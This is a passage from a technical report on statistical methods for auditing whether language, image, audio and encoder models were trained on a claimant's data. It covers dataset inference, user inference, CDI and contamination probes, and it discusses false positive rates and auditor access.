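For each of four datasets, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models trained on it and 20 trained on unrelated data. Their method was correct in all 160 tests. Even if the 80 tests of models trained on unrelated data were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 4%. A single-record method adapted for comparison wrongly flagged 41 of those 80 models.

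The harder test used models trained on similar data. The researchers split each dataset in half, removed near-duplicates, treated one half as the claimant's and fine-tuned 20 publicly available models on the other. The method made no errors on two of the datasets but wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 models on the third and 3 on the fourth. Using more local models and more types of network reduced these errors to 0 and 2, but it also made the selection of questions stricter. This often left fewer than 50 questions, so a few changed answers could reverse the result.

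These errors may occur because a model trained on one half of a dataset learns the style of answer common to both halves. They count as errors if the claimant owns only the first half. If both halves come from the same company and the question is whether a developer used any of the company's data, a positive result would be correct. An auditor should therefore test the method on models trained on similar data from other sources, because a competitor accused of using the dataset may well have trained on such data.

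The method decides by simple majority, so an auditor can't set its false positive rate, but could estimate it by running the method on many models known not to have used the data. Rewording the chatbot's answers with another model did not prevent detection, but training on only part of the dataset sometimes did. All the tested models had been fine-tuned on questions and answers, usually for several passes. An auditor could turn a novel into pairs of openings and continuations, but the results don't show whether this would detect a book that a model trained on once among trillions of other words.

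### Knowledge of a subject or training on a source

Zhu and Yang repeatedly ask a chatbot about the same person or organisation, changing the order or selection of up to 25 clues, adding clues one at a time, replacing one with a false clue, or varying how random the chatbot's output is. A classifier then examines how similar the answers are in meaning. A model that has learned about the subject should answer consistently, while one that hasn't should make up a different answer each time.

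The strategies differed most at low false positive rates. On OpenLLaMA-7B, changing the selection of clues detected 70% to 73% of people in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%. Changing only the order of the clues detected 25% to 31%, although both strategies had an AUC of about 0.97. For organisations, no strategy detected more than 27%. These percentages are imprecise because the evaluation used 200 non-members per category, so a rate of 1% means only two false positives.

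The choice of non-members is a more serious problem. The members were real people, with clues taken from their Wikipedia pages. The researchers created each non-member by joining parts of two names and adding clues from unrelated pages. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, sometimes replied that the clues looked like "a random assortment of names and dates". The classifier may therefore have learned to separate coherent clues from incoherent ones. A fairer test would use real people who do not appear in the training data, with clues that fit together. Even that test would detect only knowledge about someone like Bartz, which a chatbot can have without training on her novels.

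Questions about a text's contents come closer to what a novelist needs. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4 to write four multiple-choice questions about each record, and classify the record as a member if the tested model answers at least two correctly. They fine-tuned six language models on half of the records in each of several datasets, then asked about both halves. The average AUC was 0.873. But the threshold is lenient. If each question has four options, a model guessing at random will get at least two right 26% of the time.

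This is a single-record test, but an auditor could pool the answers to questions about a whole book. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 35% of 400 questions about Bartz's debut and 28% of 400 questions about novels it was not trained on. If the answers were independent, z would be about 2.1 and the p-value about 0.02. But answers about the same book are related, so the evidence would be weaker. The two sets of questions must also be equally easy to guess, which the auditor can check with a model released before any of the books.

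Which facts the auditor asks about matters just as much. If reviews reveal who committed a murder, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the chatbot was trained on the novel. The questions should cover details that appear only in the book, such as what a minor character keeps in a drawer. The auditor should also use a version of the chatbot that can't search the web.

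## Auditing with the model's probabilities

A court or regulator may be able to obtain more than a chatbot's answers from its developer, such as the model's loss on a given text. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues assume that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, can obtain this loss for any text even if ordinary users can't. The claimant supplies the passages it suspects were used in training and a matching comparison set, and the third party runs the audit.

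An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can use two procedures. Dataset inference tests whether the model was trained on particular texts. User inference uses new texts from a particular source to test whether the model was trained on anything from that source.

### The scores

Dataset inference calculates 52 membership scores for each passage. Many differ only slightly. For example, one uses the loss and another uses the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Most of the 52 scores belong to one of five types.

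Suppose each word in the sentence "She kept the pearls in a tobacco tin" is one token. A model assigns the eight words log-probabilities of −3, −4, −1, −8, −1, −1.5, −9 and −0.5.

| Score | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average negative log-probability | 28 / 8 = 3.5 nats (perplexity 33) |
| Min-K% | Average log-probability of the K% least probable tokens | With K = 25, "pearls" and "tobacco" average −8.5 |
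| Compression ratio | Perplexity divided by the size of the compressed text | 33 / 320 bits = 0.10 |
| Perturbation ratio | Perplexity of the text divided by that of an altered copy | With "jewels" for "pearls", 33 / 40 = 0.82 |
| Reference score | Loss minus a reference model's loss | 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1 |

Min-K% leaves out the words that any model would predict easily. The compression ratio corrects for repetitive text, which has a low perplexity even if the model never trained on it. For the perturbation ratio, the auditor alters a copy of the text by changing spacing, letter case or spelling, deleting words, or substituting synonyms. A model that trained on the original should predict it better than the altered copy. In a variant called DetectGPT, another language model rewrites short stretches of the text.

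An altered copy may also be harder to predict just because it reads less naturally. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from the training data with comparison sentences built from them. A one-billion-parameter model's loss separated the two with an AUC of 0.60 for ordinary sentences, but the signal was no stronger for sentences with 1,000 copies in the training data than for sentences with one. If training had caused the whole difference, the signal should have grown with the number of copies. It rose only above 1,000 copies, and the AUC was 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Dataset inference is less exposed to this problem because the auditor alters the suspect and comparison passages in the same way, so any effect common to both cancels out.

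Repetition can affect the loss despite the flat result. Banaei and colleagues tested whole research papers with a near-perfect reference model and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 1 to 32. The loss on a single sentence is probably too noisy to show this.

For the reference scores, Maini and colleagues used four small models trained on synthetic or freely licensed text, so these models were unlikely to have trained on the suspect passages. But they differ greatly from the audited models, and experiments by Banaei and colleagues show how much a closely matched model improves a reference score.

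### The dataset inference procedure

The audit has six steps:

1. The auditor randomly divides the suspect passages into two parts, A and B, and does the same with the comparison passages.
2. For every passage in A, the auditor calculates the 52 scores and puts them on a common scale. The auditor then replaces the highest and lowest 2.5% of values of each score with the average, so that a few odd passages don't dominate.
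3. The auditor fits a linear model that predicts 0 for suspect passages and 1 for comparison passages. This gives each score a weight.
4. The auditor calculates the scores for B and uses the weights to combine them into one value per passage, then discards the highest and lowest 2.5% of these values.
5. A one-sided t-test checks whether the suspect passages in B have a lower average value than the comparison passages.
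6. The auditor repeats the procedure with ten different random splits and combines the p-values.

Suppose B contains 1,000 passages of each kind. The suspect passages average 0.49 and the comparison passages 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/1,000) = 0.0045, so t is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.000004. The two groups overlap almost completely, so the values would be useless for classifying a single passage.

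The split into A and B prevents the auditor from mistaking a chance pattern for evidence. With 52 adjustable weights, a linear model will always find some combination of scores that separates the two sets in A. If the combination reflects only chance, it should fail on the new passages in B.

This protection depends on A and B being independent, so the auditor should keep all passages from a book in the same part, as with a blind classifier. If the claimant has only one novel, the best option is to keep each chapter whole, although chapters of the same novel still resemble each other.

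If the model has memorised a few passages almost word for word, discarding extreme values may remove those passages. An auditor could examine the discarded passages separately, but should decide how to do so before seeing the scores.

### Combining the p-values

The ten splits use many of the same passages, so their p-values are not independent and the auditor can't multiply them together. Maini and colleagues combine them with the formula

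combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, and ten of 0.5 combine to 0.999. The combined value is never lower than the highest of the ten, so one split with a high p-value prevents a positive result.

The formula is cautious. Doubling the average p-value would also give a valid combined p-value, no matter how the splits depend on each other, because the average of valid p-values is below a threshold t at most 2t of the time. If all ten p-values were 0.01, this method would give 0.02. Oddly, the formula also gives a weaker result when there are more splits. With 100 splits that each give 0.01, the combined value is 0.63. An auditor needs to fix the number of splits in advance, because otherwise a claimant could use fewer and a developer could insist on more.

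### Why the weights must be learned for each kind of text

A score that works on one kind of text can fail on another. Maini and colleagues found that substituting synonyms gave a high AUC on philosophy papers but an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts. Perturbation scores were essential for web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They did not help with OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages, where perplexity was needed. DetectGPT did much better than any other score on two collections of books, so it is worth including in an audit of a novel.

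An auditor also cannot predict how well scores will work together from how well each works alone. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%, had a higher AUC alone than Min-K% did (0.559 versus 0.527). Yet adding Min-K% to the near-perfect reference score raised its AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, while adding Min-K%++ lowered it to 0.665.

If learned weights can be either positive or negative, an audit may treat a suspect set as trained on because its text is harder to predict than the comparison text. In Maini and colleagues' results, most scores had a positive weight for some parts of the Pile and a negative weight for others, although training should push each score in only one direction. Some reversals are expected because the 52 scores overlap so heavily.

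Zhao and colleagues prevent this in their version of the test by keeping the weights positive. In one of their experiments, removing that restriction lowered the p-value for unseen text from 1.0 to 0.43, which is closer to a false positive but still far from one.

### Results on the Pile and the choice of threshold

Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on all 20 parts of the Pile, with the training text as the suspect set and the validation text as the comparison set. With 1,000 records and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part and often below 10⁻³⁰. The procedure generally worked better on larger models and on models whose training data still contained duplicates.

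Their check on two unseen halves of the validation text gave no false positives in 20 tests. Even if the tests were independent, this result would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14%.

If each t-test is valid, a threshold of 0.1 on the combined value gives a false positive in at most 2.1% of tests of unseen data, because the combining formula only produces a value below 0.1 when the average p-value is below about 0.0105. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive could still be as high as 35%. With an ordinary p-value, the same threshold would allow a false positive in one in ten tests, and the chance of at least one in 20 would be 88%.

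This is too high for an accusation, especially because a publisher might test dozens of authors against several models and publicise only the positive results. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% over 20 tests, the auditor can require a combined p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. A stricter threshold would miss few true cases where the evidence is as strong as in many of the Pile results.

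No threshold protects against a badly matched comparison set. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which their model had trained on. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers.

### Later tests of dataset inference

Zarzecki and colleagues also ran ordinary dataset inference on the Pile texts and Pythia models that they used to test synthetic comparison sets. It gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, with no false positives. In the other four, it failed to detect training on Common Crawl pages.

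The choice of scores may explain these errors. Zarzecki and colleagues used four scores based on perplexity, token probabilities and compression. They didn't use perturbation-based scores, which Maini and colleagues had found essential for Common Crawl. A negative result from a reduced set of scores is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the text.

They also tested CoDeC, which measures how a model's predictions change when it first reads another record from the same dataset. This extra record usually helps if the data is unfamiliar, since it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the extra record adds little and can make the predictions worse. CoDeC's score is the share of records for which the extra record lowers the average log-probability. A score above 0.8 counts as evidence of training, and one below 0.6 as evidence against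 it.

On the Pile, CoDeC gave a positive result for training in all 32 cases, including the 16 in which the model had not trained on the text. Those 16 results are errors if the audit is meant to determine whether the model trained on those exact records. But the unseen text came from the same sources as the training text, so CoDeC may be detecting the model's familiarity with a source.

Zarzecki and colleagues tested 25 models in all, including medical and Polish-language ones. Dataset inference, CoDeC and the version with synthetic comparison text gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 cases across all the tests, including those on the Pile. The errors include the false positives for dataset inference on OLMo 2 described earlier.

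Maini and colleagues report p-values but not how often the test detects training at a given false positive rate. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measured performance on text ranging from a sentence to a collection of 500 documents, using ten scores and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Amount of text | arXiv papers, AUC | Hacker News, AUC | Wikipedia, AUC |
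|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Collections of a few dozen arXiv papers gave AUCs barely above 0.5. The Hacker News figure for 500 documents has a large reported uncertainty, ±0.34. Combining documents also helped less than the simple pooling formula predicts. If Wikipedia articles gave independent evidence with an AUC of 0.56 each, 500 of them should give an AUC above 0.99. This comparison is rough because the AUCs for single articles and for collections are based on different statistics, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from small tests.

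These figures also depend on having texts confirmed to be in the training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. Puerto and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 texts known to be in the training data and 1,000 known to be outside it. Maini and colleagues don't need confirmed training texts because they fit the weights on part of the suspect set, which they have to set aside for that purpose.

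Fine-tuned models are easier to audit. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi et al., 2025) fine-tuned open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on text from several domains. It typically needed only about 40 ordinary records to get a p-value below 0.05.

### The user-inference test

Kandpal and colleagues designed their test for fine-tuned models, such as an email assistant that a company has trained on its employees' messages. The auditor needs some of an employee's emails and a reference model, ideally the same model before fine-tuning. For m documents, the statistic is

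T = (1/m) × sum of [log(probability under the fine-tuned model) − log(probability under the reference model)]

Suppose an employee supplies five emails. The table gives each email's log-probability in nats, added up over all its tokens.

| Email | Fine-tuned model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −212 | −221 | 9 |
| 2 | −148 | −151 | 3 |
| 3 | −305 | −303 | −2 |
| 4 | −97 | −108 | 11 |
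| 5 | −260 | −264 | 4 |

The differences add up to 25, so T is 5.0 nats per email. Long emails can affect the result more than short ones because the calculation uses the probability of the whole text.

A positive T is not enough to show that the developer used this employee's emails. Fine-tuning on other people's emails also teaches a model about greetings, meetings and office vocabulary, which makes most emails more probable. A t-test on the five differences would give a p-value of about 0.05, but it would only test whether the fine-tuned model predicts these emails better than the reference model does.

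The auditor should instead calculate T for similar people whose emails were not in the training data. If 4 of 99 such people have a T of 5.0 or more, the employee's p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 99) = 0.05. Each of these people should supply about as many emails as the employee, because an average over fewer emails varies more.

Kandpal and colleagues derive the statistic by asking which of the two models is more likely to have generated the documents. This is a simpler problem than the auditor's, and the likelihood ratio is the best possible test for it. But neither model wrote the emails, so the ratio doesn't directly give the probability of a false accusation. The auditor has to estimate that probability using people whose emails weren't in the training data.

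### How well user inference works

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the texts of half the people or websites in each dataset. They set aside a tenth of every person's or website's documents for the audit.

| Dataset | Each source is | Number of sources | AUC | Detected at 1% FPR | Detected at 5% FPR | Detected at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
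| Enron emails | A sender | 136 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% | 57.4% |
| CC News articles | A website | 2,839 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| arXiv abstracts | A submitter | 16,511 | 0.57 | 2.2% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| Reddit comments | An account | 5,194 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 15.5% |

The Enron senders were the easiest to detect, probably because each supplied a large share of the training data and their emails contained distinctive names and signatures. Proposition 1 predicts that both factors help. When the researchers inserted the same ten-token phrase into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. For CC News, part of the signal came from articles that appeared more than once on the same website.

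Even on Enron, the test detected few people at the low false positive rates an accusation requires. Half of the 136 senders were in the training data, so the 4.4% detection rate corresponds to 3 of 68 people. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 12%. A single false positive among the other 68 senders would be a rate of 1.5%, so the experiment can't show how the test performs at a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

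More documents from the same source helped only a little. On CC News, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. If articles from the same website gave independent evidence, 50 of them would have raised it to about 0.98. Much of the variation in T therefore seems to come from differences between websites, which more articles from one site can't average out. A claimant may gain more from a better reference model or more comparison sources than from a larger sample of their own writing.

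The choice of reference model mattered most for emails. On Enron, the AUC was 0.88 with the original GPT-Neo, but 0.78 with OPT and 0.74 with GPT-2, which are similar in size. On CC News, GPT-2 worked as well as GPT-Neo. Averaging the differences worked better than using only the largest one, which gave an AUC of 0.71 on Enron, or only the smallest, which gave 0.58.

The reference model, GPT-Neo, had already been pretrained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. Kandpal and colleagues argue that this probably made detection harder, because earlier training leaves less for fine-tuning to improve. Email threads could make detection easier, because an email kept for the audit may quote one from the training data, so an auditor should remove quoted messages first.

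A larger model did not make sources easier to detect. On CC News, the AUC was 0.66 for the model with 125 million parameters and 0.65 for one with 1.3 billion. The larger model predicted all the articles better, but the gap between articles from sources in the training data and articles from other sources was about the same. Both models are very small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

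### Choosing between the two tests

| | Dataset inference | User inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the model trained on these texts | Whether the model trained on anything from this source |
| Texts from the claimant | The suspect texts, often hundreds of passages | New texts from the same source, sometimes only a few |
| Comparison data | Unseen passages that match the suspect texts | Texts from similar sources outside the training data |
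| Reference model | Optional | Required, ideally the model before fine-tuning |
| Likely cause of a false positive | The suspect and comparison texts differ | The model trained on very similar sources |

Dataset inference suits Bartz better than user inference. She has the exact text of her novels, and a court case would concern those books. Her main difficulty is finding comparison passages because, as Zhou and colleagues also point out, an author can't easily produce more unpublished pages of the same kind. User inference would be a poor choice even if she had new writing to test, because her work is a tiny share of a large model's training data and a suitable reference model is unlikely to exist.

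By contrast, an employee who suspects that a company has fine-tuned an assistant on staff emails may no longer have the old messages but can supply new ones, and the original model may be public. The company would probably have to identify some staff whose emails it did not use, so that the auditor can set the threshold.

If the employee does have the old messages, the auditor can combine both methods by adding the log ratio of the fine-tuned and original models' probabilities to the scores used in dataset inference. The auditor then has the closely matched reference model that Maini and colleagues lacked, but still needs comparison emails that the model was not trained on.

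## Auditing with weights and internal activity

An auditor who holds a model's weights can run any number of queries and calculate the loss on any input. The auditor can also record the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and calculate *gradients*, which measure how much the loss would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Public interfaces rarely offer any of this. An image generator's website, for example, returns a new picture but doesn't provide the loss on an existing one.

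### Image generators

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. For each training image x, the training program picks a noise level and mixes in random noise ε:

noised image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The value of a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises. The model receives the noised image and predicts the noise, and its loss is the squared error of the prediction. This loss tends to be slightly lower for images the model trained on. The size of the difference depends on the noise level, because a little noise is easy to predict on any image, while a lot leaves hardly any of the image to recognise.

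In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) applied four single-image tests based on these prediction errors to eight diffusion models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tests detected on average between 1.0% and 2.2% of training images, hardly better than guessing. Earlier papers had reported much better results, which Dubiński and colleagues attribute partly to the use of small models and of unseen images from a different collection than the training images.

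Their own method, CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification), pools the evidence from many images:

1. The artist supplies published images that the developer may have used, and unpublished images of the same kind.
2. For each image, the auditor calculates the scores from the single-image tests and three new kinds of feature. *Multiple loss* is the loss at ten noise levels. *Gradient masking* uses gradients to find the 20% of the noised image that most affects the loss, replaces it with pure noise, and measures the model's error there. *Noise optimisation* searches for the change to the noised image that most reduces the loss, then records the size of the change and the remaining error.
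3. The auditor fits a logistic regression, which turns the features into one score, on four fifths of the images and applies it to the remaining fifth. Rotating the fifths gives every image a score from a regression that was not fitted to it.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the published images score higher on average. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence of training.

The rotation helps artists with small collections, because no image has to be set aside just for fitting the weights.

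The researchers repeated the audit on 1,000 random selections of images and averaged the p-values. The table shows how many suspect images, with an equal number of comparison images, brought the average below 0.01. The number in each model's name is the image width in pixels. The pass counts are estimates based on the reported training steps and batch sizes.

| Model | Training images | Passes over the data | Images needed with the weights | Images needed with noise predictions only |
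|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM 256 | 1.28 million | 170 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| U-ViT 256 | 1.28 million | 400 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| DiT 256 | 1.28 million | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| U-ViT 512 | 1.28 million | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| DiT 512 | 1.28 million | 80 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| U-ViT 256, no captions | 83,000 | 3,100 | 300 | 400 |
| U-ViT 256, captions | 83,000 | 3,100 | 200 | 200 |
| U-ViT 256, captions, more layers | 83,000 | 3,100 | 70 | 70 |

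The audits that needed the fewest images were of models that had processed each training image about 3,000 times. A commercial generator trained on billions of images would process each one far less often, so auditing it would probably take many more images than any audit in the table. Other factors matter too, since auditing the DiT models took fewer images than auditing LDM, even though the DiT models made fewer passes.

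Dubiński and colleagues estimate that, with 500 suspect images and a 1% false positive rate, the audit would detect training between 19% and 85% of the time for the five models trained on 1.28 million images, and almost always for the other three. An artist can make up for a shortage of unpublished images with more published ones. With a tenth as many comparison images as suspect images, the audit needed 8,000 suspect images instead of 6,000 for the hardest model, and 300 instead of 70 for the easiest. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using sketches of published works for comparison, but sketches may differ from finished pictures, as drafts differ from published chapters.

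When both sets contained only unseen images, the p-values averaged between 0.38 and 0.40. These averages are far above the 0.01 threshold, but valid p-values would average at least 0.5, so the test seems slightly biased towards reporting use. The averages also don't show how often an audit's p-value would fall below 0.01.

### Audio generators

*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to audio. It used CDI's features for AudioLDM2 and TANGO because they are diffusion models. AudioGen and FIGARO generate a sequence of tokens, as language models do, so it used scores based on token probabilities for them.

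| Model | Training data | AUC of the best single-recording test | Recordings needed for a group audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

Single-recording tests were close to guessing on three of the four models, but the group audit detected training in all four. TANGO was the easiest to audit, probably because of its small training set. Its result agrees with the pooling formula, which gives about 19 recordings for an AUC of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01. For FIGARO, the same formula gives about 3,000 recordings, ten times the reported number. Combining several scores may explain part of this difference, but such a large reduction needs replication.

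Proboszcz and colleagues think most individual artists own too few recordings for such an audit, though media companies may have enough. Many of the test clips last ten seconds, and 900 clips of that length total two and a half hours. A musician could cut that much from a few albums, but clips from the same song would provide less evidence than clips from separate recordings.

Tests on single recordings have remained weak on newer systems. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models that accept audio and found that adapted versions of existing tests performed close to chance. Their own method, which has the model write questions about a recording and then scores the probabilities of its answers, reached an AUC of 0.60.

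### Encoders

An *encoder* turns an image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, which other programs can use for search or classification. Many encoders learn from unlabelled images, so they have no boundary between labels for a test like Blind Walk to measure. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) instead compare the distribution of representations for training images with that for unseen images. They designed the test to detect stolen copies of an encoder, but it can also show whether an encoder was trained on a given dataset.

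The auditor splits the suspect images into two parts and fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the encoder's representations of the first part. The auditor then calculates the log-probability, under this mixture, of each representation from the second part and from a set of unseen images. If the encoder was trained on all the suspect images, the second part should have a higher average log-probability than the unseen images. The auditor compares the two averages with a one-sided t-test.

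For three encoders tested on their own training data, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻¹²⁵ to 10⁻¹³. For six encoders trained independently on other data, they ranged from 0.075 to 0.62. None of the six was a false positive at the 5% level, but six tests are too few to show that the false positive rate is low.

The p-values were also erratic for stolen copies. A copy trained on 10,000 of the original encoder's outputs had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰, while one trained on 30,000 had a p-value of 0.09, although more outputs should have produced a closer copy and stronger evidence. A very small p-value from this test is therefore not a reliable measure of how strong the evidence is.

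The test also needs a lot of data. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, Dziedzic and colleagues used 100,000 training images to fit the mixture and another 100,000 for the comparison. Two later methods need far fewer images.

*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses only 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 1,300, to audit *contrastive* encoders. These encoders learn to give similar representations to different crops of the same image. After training, crops of a training image should have more similar representations than crops of an unseen image. The auditor measures this difference between the suspect images and unseen images, on both the disputed encoder and a shadow encoder that did not train on the suspect images. A difference could also arise because the suspect images have more uniform backgrounds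 than the unseen ones, but then both encoders should show it, so comparing them helps to rule this out.

*Masked* models learn by filling in hidden parts of an image or text, and the contrastive method doesn't work on them. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to reconstruct the missing parts of a representation, then tests whether reconstruction is easier for suspect images than for unseen ones. The final t-test compares 30 pairs of averages, with each average taken from a random sample of 1,024 images. These samples can overlap, and drawing more of them lowers the p-value for any fixed difference between the two collections. An auditor should therefore fix the number of samples in advance and treat the p-value as approximate.

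All three methods use only the encoder's output, so an auditor without the weights could run them on an encoder that a company offers as an online service.

### Fingerprints in a text classifier

*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of a dataset in the associations a text classifier has learned between words and labels. For instance, "Monday" might appear mostly in sad messages in one collection of posts. A classifier trained on that collection may learn this association even though it is an accident of how the posts were gathered.

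To measure how strongly a classifier associates keywords with labels, the auditor records the last-layer activations for each keyword and computes their cosine similarity to the classifier's weights for each label. The auditor then subtracts the keyword's lowest similarity from all of its similarities. For example, if "Monday" has similarities of 0.10 with "happy", 0.25 with "sad" and 0.15 with "angry", the results are 0, 0.15 and 0.05. The results for thousands of keywords together form the model's fingerprint. The auditor then trains a reference model on the suspect dataset alone and calculates the correlation between the two models' fingerprints. A high correlation suggests that the disputed model also trained on the dataset.

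Gobeajă and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets in three groups: four of emotional text, three of English by non-native writers and five of medical abstracts. They trained a model with 14 million parameters in 27 configurations. Twelve configurations used a single dataset, twelve used all but one of the datasets in a group, and three used a whole group.

They first checked whether a fingerprint reflects a particular dataset. They compared a model trained on the whole group with one trained without a given dataset, subtracting the second model's fingerprint from the first's. The difference always matched the missing dataset best. This check requires models that an outside auditor wouldn't have. The practical test, which needs only the disputed model and the reference model, had an AUC of 0.98 on emotional text. It beat the best alternative by over 60% on medical abstracts but was about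 3% worse on non-native English.

The researchers made the medical test easier for the method by dividing one collection into five datasets by topic, which gave each a distinctive vocabulary. They also calculated each AUC from only three to five datasets, counting results for separate labels in the same dataset as additional observations. They acknowledge that a very similar dataset could produce the same fingerprint. The test needs a classifier with fixed labels and a reference model trained from the same starting point, so auditors can't apply it directly to a chatbot or a novel.

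### Probing for test questions

A language model trained on a benchmark's test questions may score misleadingly high, a problem known as *contamination*. An auditor can look for it in the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token that every layer of the model reads and adds to. The auditor trains a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to tell suspect questions from comparison questions using these numbers.

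The probe may succeed because the two sets differ in topic or wording. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses several controls to separate such differences from the effects of training:

- A blind classifier must be unable to tell the two sets apart. If it can, the audit gives no verdict.
- The probe uses activations from before the answer appears. Otherwise it might detect only that the model finds one set of answers easier.
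- The test statistic measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Differences in wording are already present in the first layer, while a signal from training should appear deeper in the model.
- The auditor runs a placebo test on comparison questions alone, split into two groups whose wording differs about as much as that of the real sets. The auditor subtracts the change in accuracy found in this test.
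- The auditor shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time to find out how large a result chance can produce.

If the probe's accuracy rises from 52% in the first layer to 56% in the middle of the model, but also rises from 52% to 55% in the placebo test, only one percentage point is possible evidence of training. In Braun's experiments, accuracy in the placebo test varied by up to 29 points between layers, so an auditor who skipped the placebo test could easily report contamination that wasn't there.

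With these controls, Braun found no contamination in any of the four comparisons between the Pile's training and validation text. On WikiMIA, whose members and non-members come from different dates, the blind classifier was about 86% accurate, so the audit was inconclusive.

Braun also tested models with 1.4 billion parameters that other researchers had deliberately trained on 7 or 50 copies of some benchmark questions. The researchers had chosen these questions at random, so the unused ones were an ideal comparison set. One of the four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but that was for 7 copies, and 50 should leave a stronger trace. The placebo correction also varied greatly with how Braun split the questions. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.07, so the method did not reliably detect even 50 copies. It might miss a signal that is equally strong in every layer, because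 it measures only changes between layers.

### How much the weights help

A fair test of white-box access compares audits of the same model on the same data. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, an auditor limited to noise predictions needed about a third more images on average than one with the weights, though both needed the same number for four of the eight models. Much of CDI's improvement over the existing scores came from the multiple loss feature, which doesn't need the weights. For DiT 512, adding it reduced the number of images needed from 8,000 to 2,000, and adding the two gradient-based features reduced it to 1,000.

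Gradients did not help single-recording tests of audio models. On TANGO, the ordinary loss had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.51 for gradient masking and 0.52 for noise optimisation. On AudioLDM2, multiple loss did better than either gradient-based score. On image classifiers, Blind Walk usually did better than MinGD, even though MinGD uses the weights.

Tests that use activations have had mixed results. Braun quotes an earlier comparison on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions. For questions the models had trained on once, an activation probe had an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the best test based on probabilities. For questions they had trained on twice, the figures were 0.52 and 0.50. In Xu and Li's results for review writers, using internal activity raised accuracy by about six percentage points over using the final layer's output alone. The method of Gobeajă and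 colleagues did much better on medical text than tests based on outputs, but it also did much better than another test that uses the model's internals, so access to internals alone doesn't explain the gain.

Weights are often useful mainly because they let the auditor calculate losses and probabilities that the public interface does not provide. CDI needs at least the model's noise predictions at chosen noise levels, and an auditor with the weights can produce them without the developer's help. Experiments by Banaei and colleagues suggest that a closely matched reference model may be even more useful than internal activity. An auditor negotiating for access should therefore ask for the final weights, earlier checkpoints, and any other model trained on nearly the same data.

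### Who can obtain this access

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an artist could hire an expert to run CDI on an open image generator without the developer's permission. For closed models, Gobeajă and colleagues expect audits of this kind to happen inside the company, when one organisation hands a model to another, or when a regulator checks where the training data came from. CDI's designers expect a trusted arbitrator to examine the model during legal proceedings. A novelist suing the developer of a closed chatbot would probably need a court order to have the model examined this way.

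Records of the training process may be harder to obtain than the weights. Xie and colleagues note in their paper on contrastive encoders that developers of commercially valuable models are rarely willing to disclose their training data, code and checkpoints.

A developer could also alter a model before handing it over. Braun warns that this can remove the kind of signal a linear probe detects while leaving the model's behaviour largely unchanged. An auditor who checks that the supplied model gives the same answers as the public service might therefore miss the alteration.

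## Reading a negative result and measuring partial use

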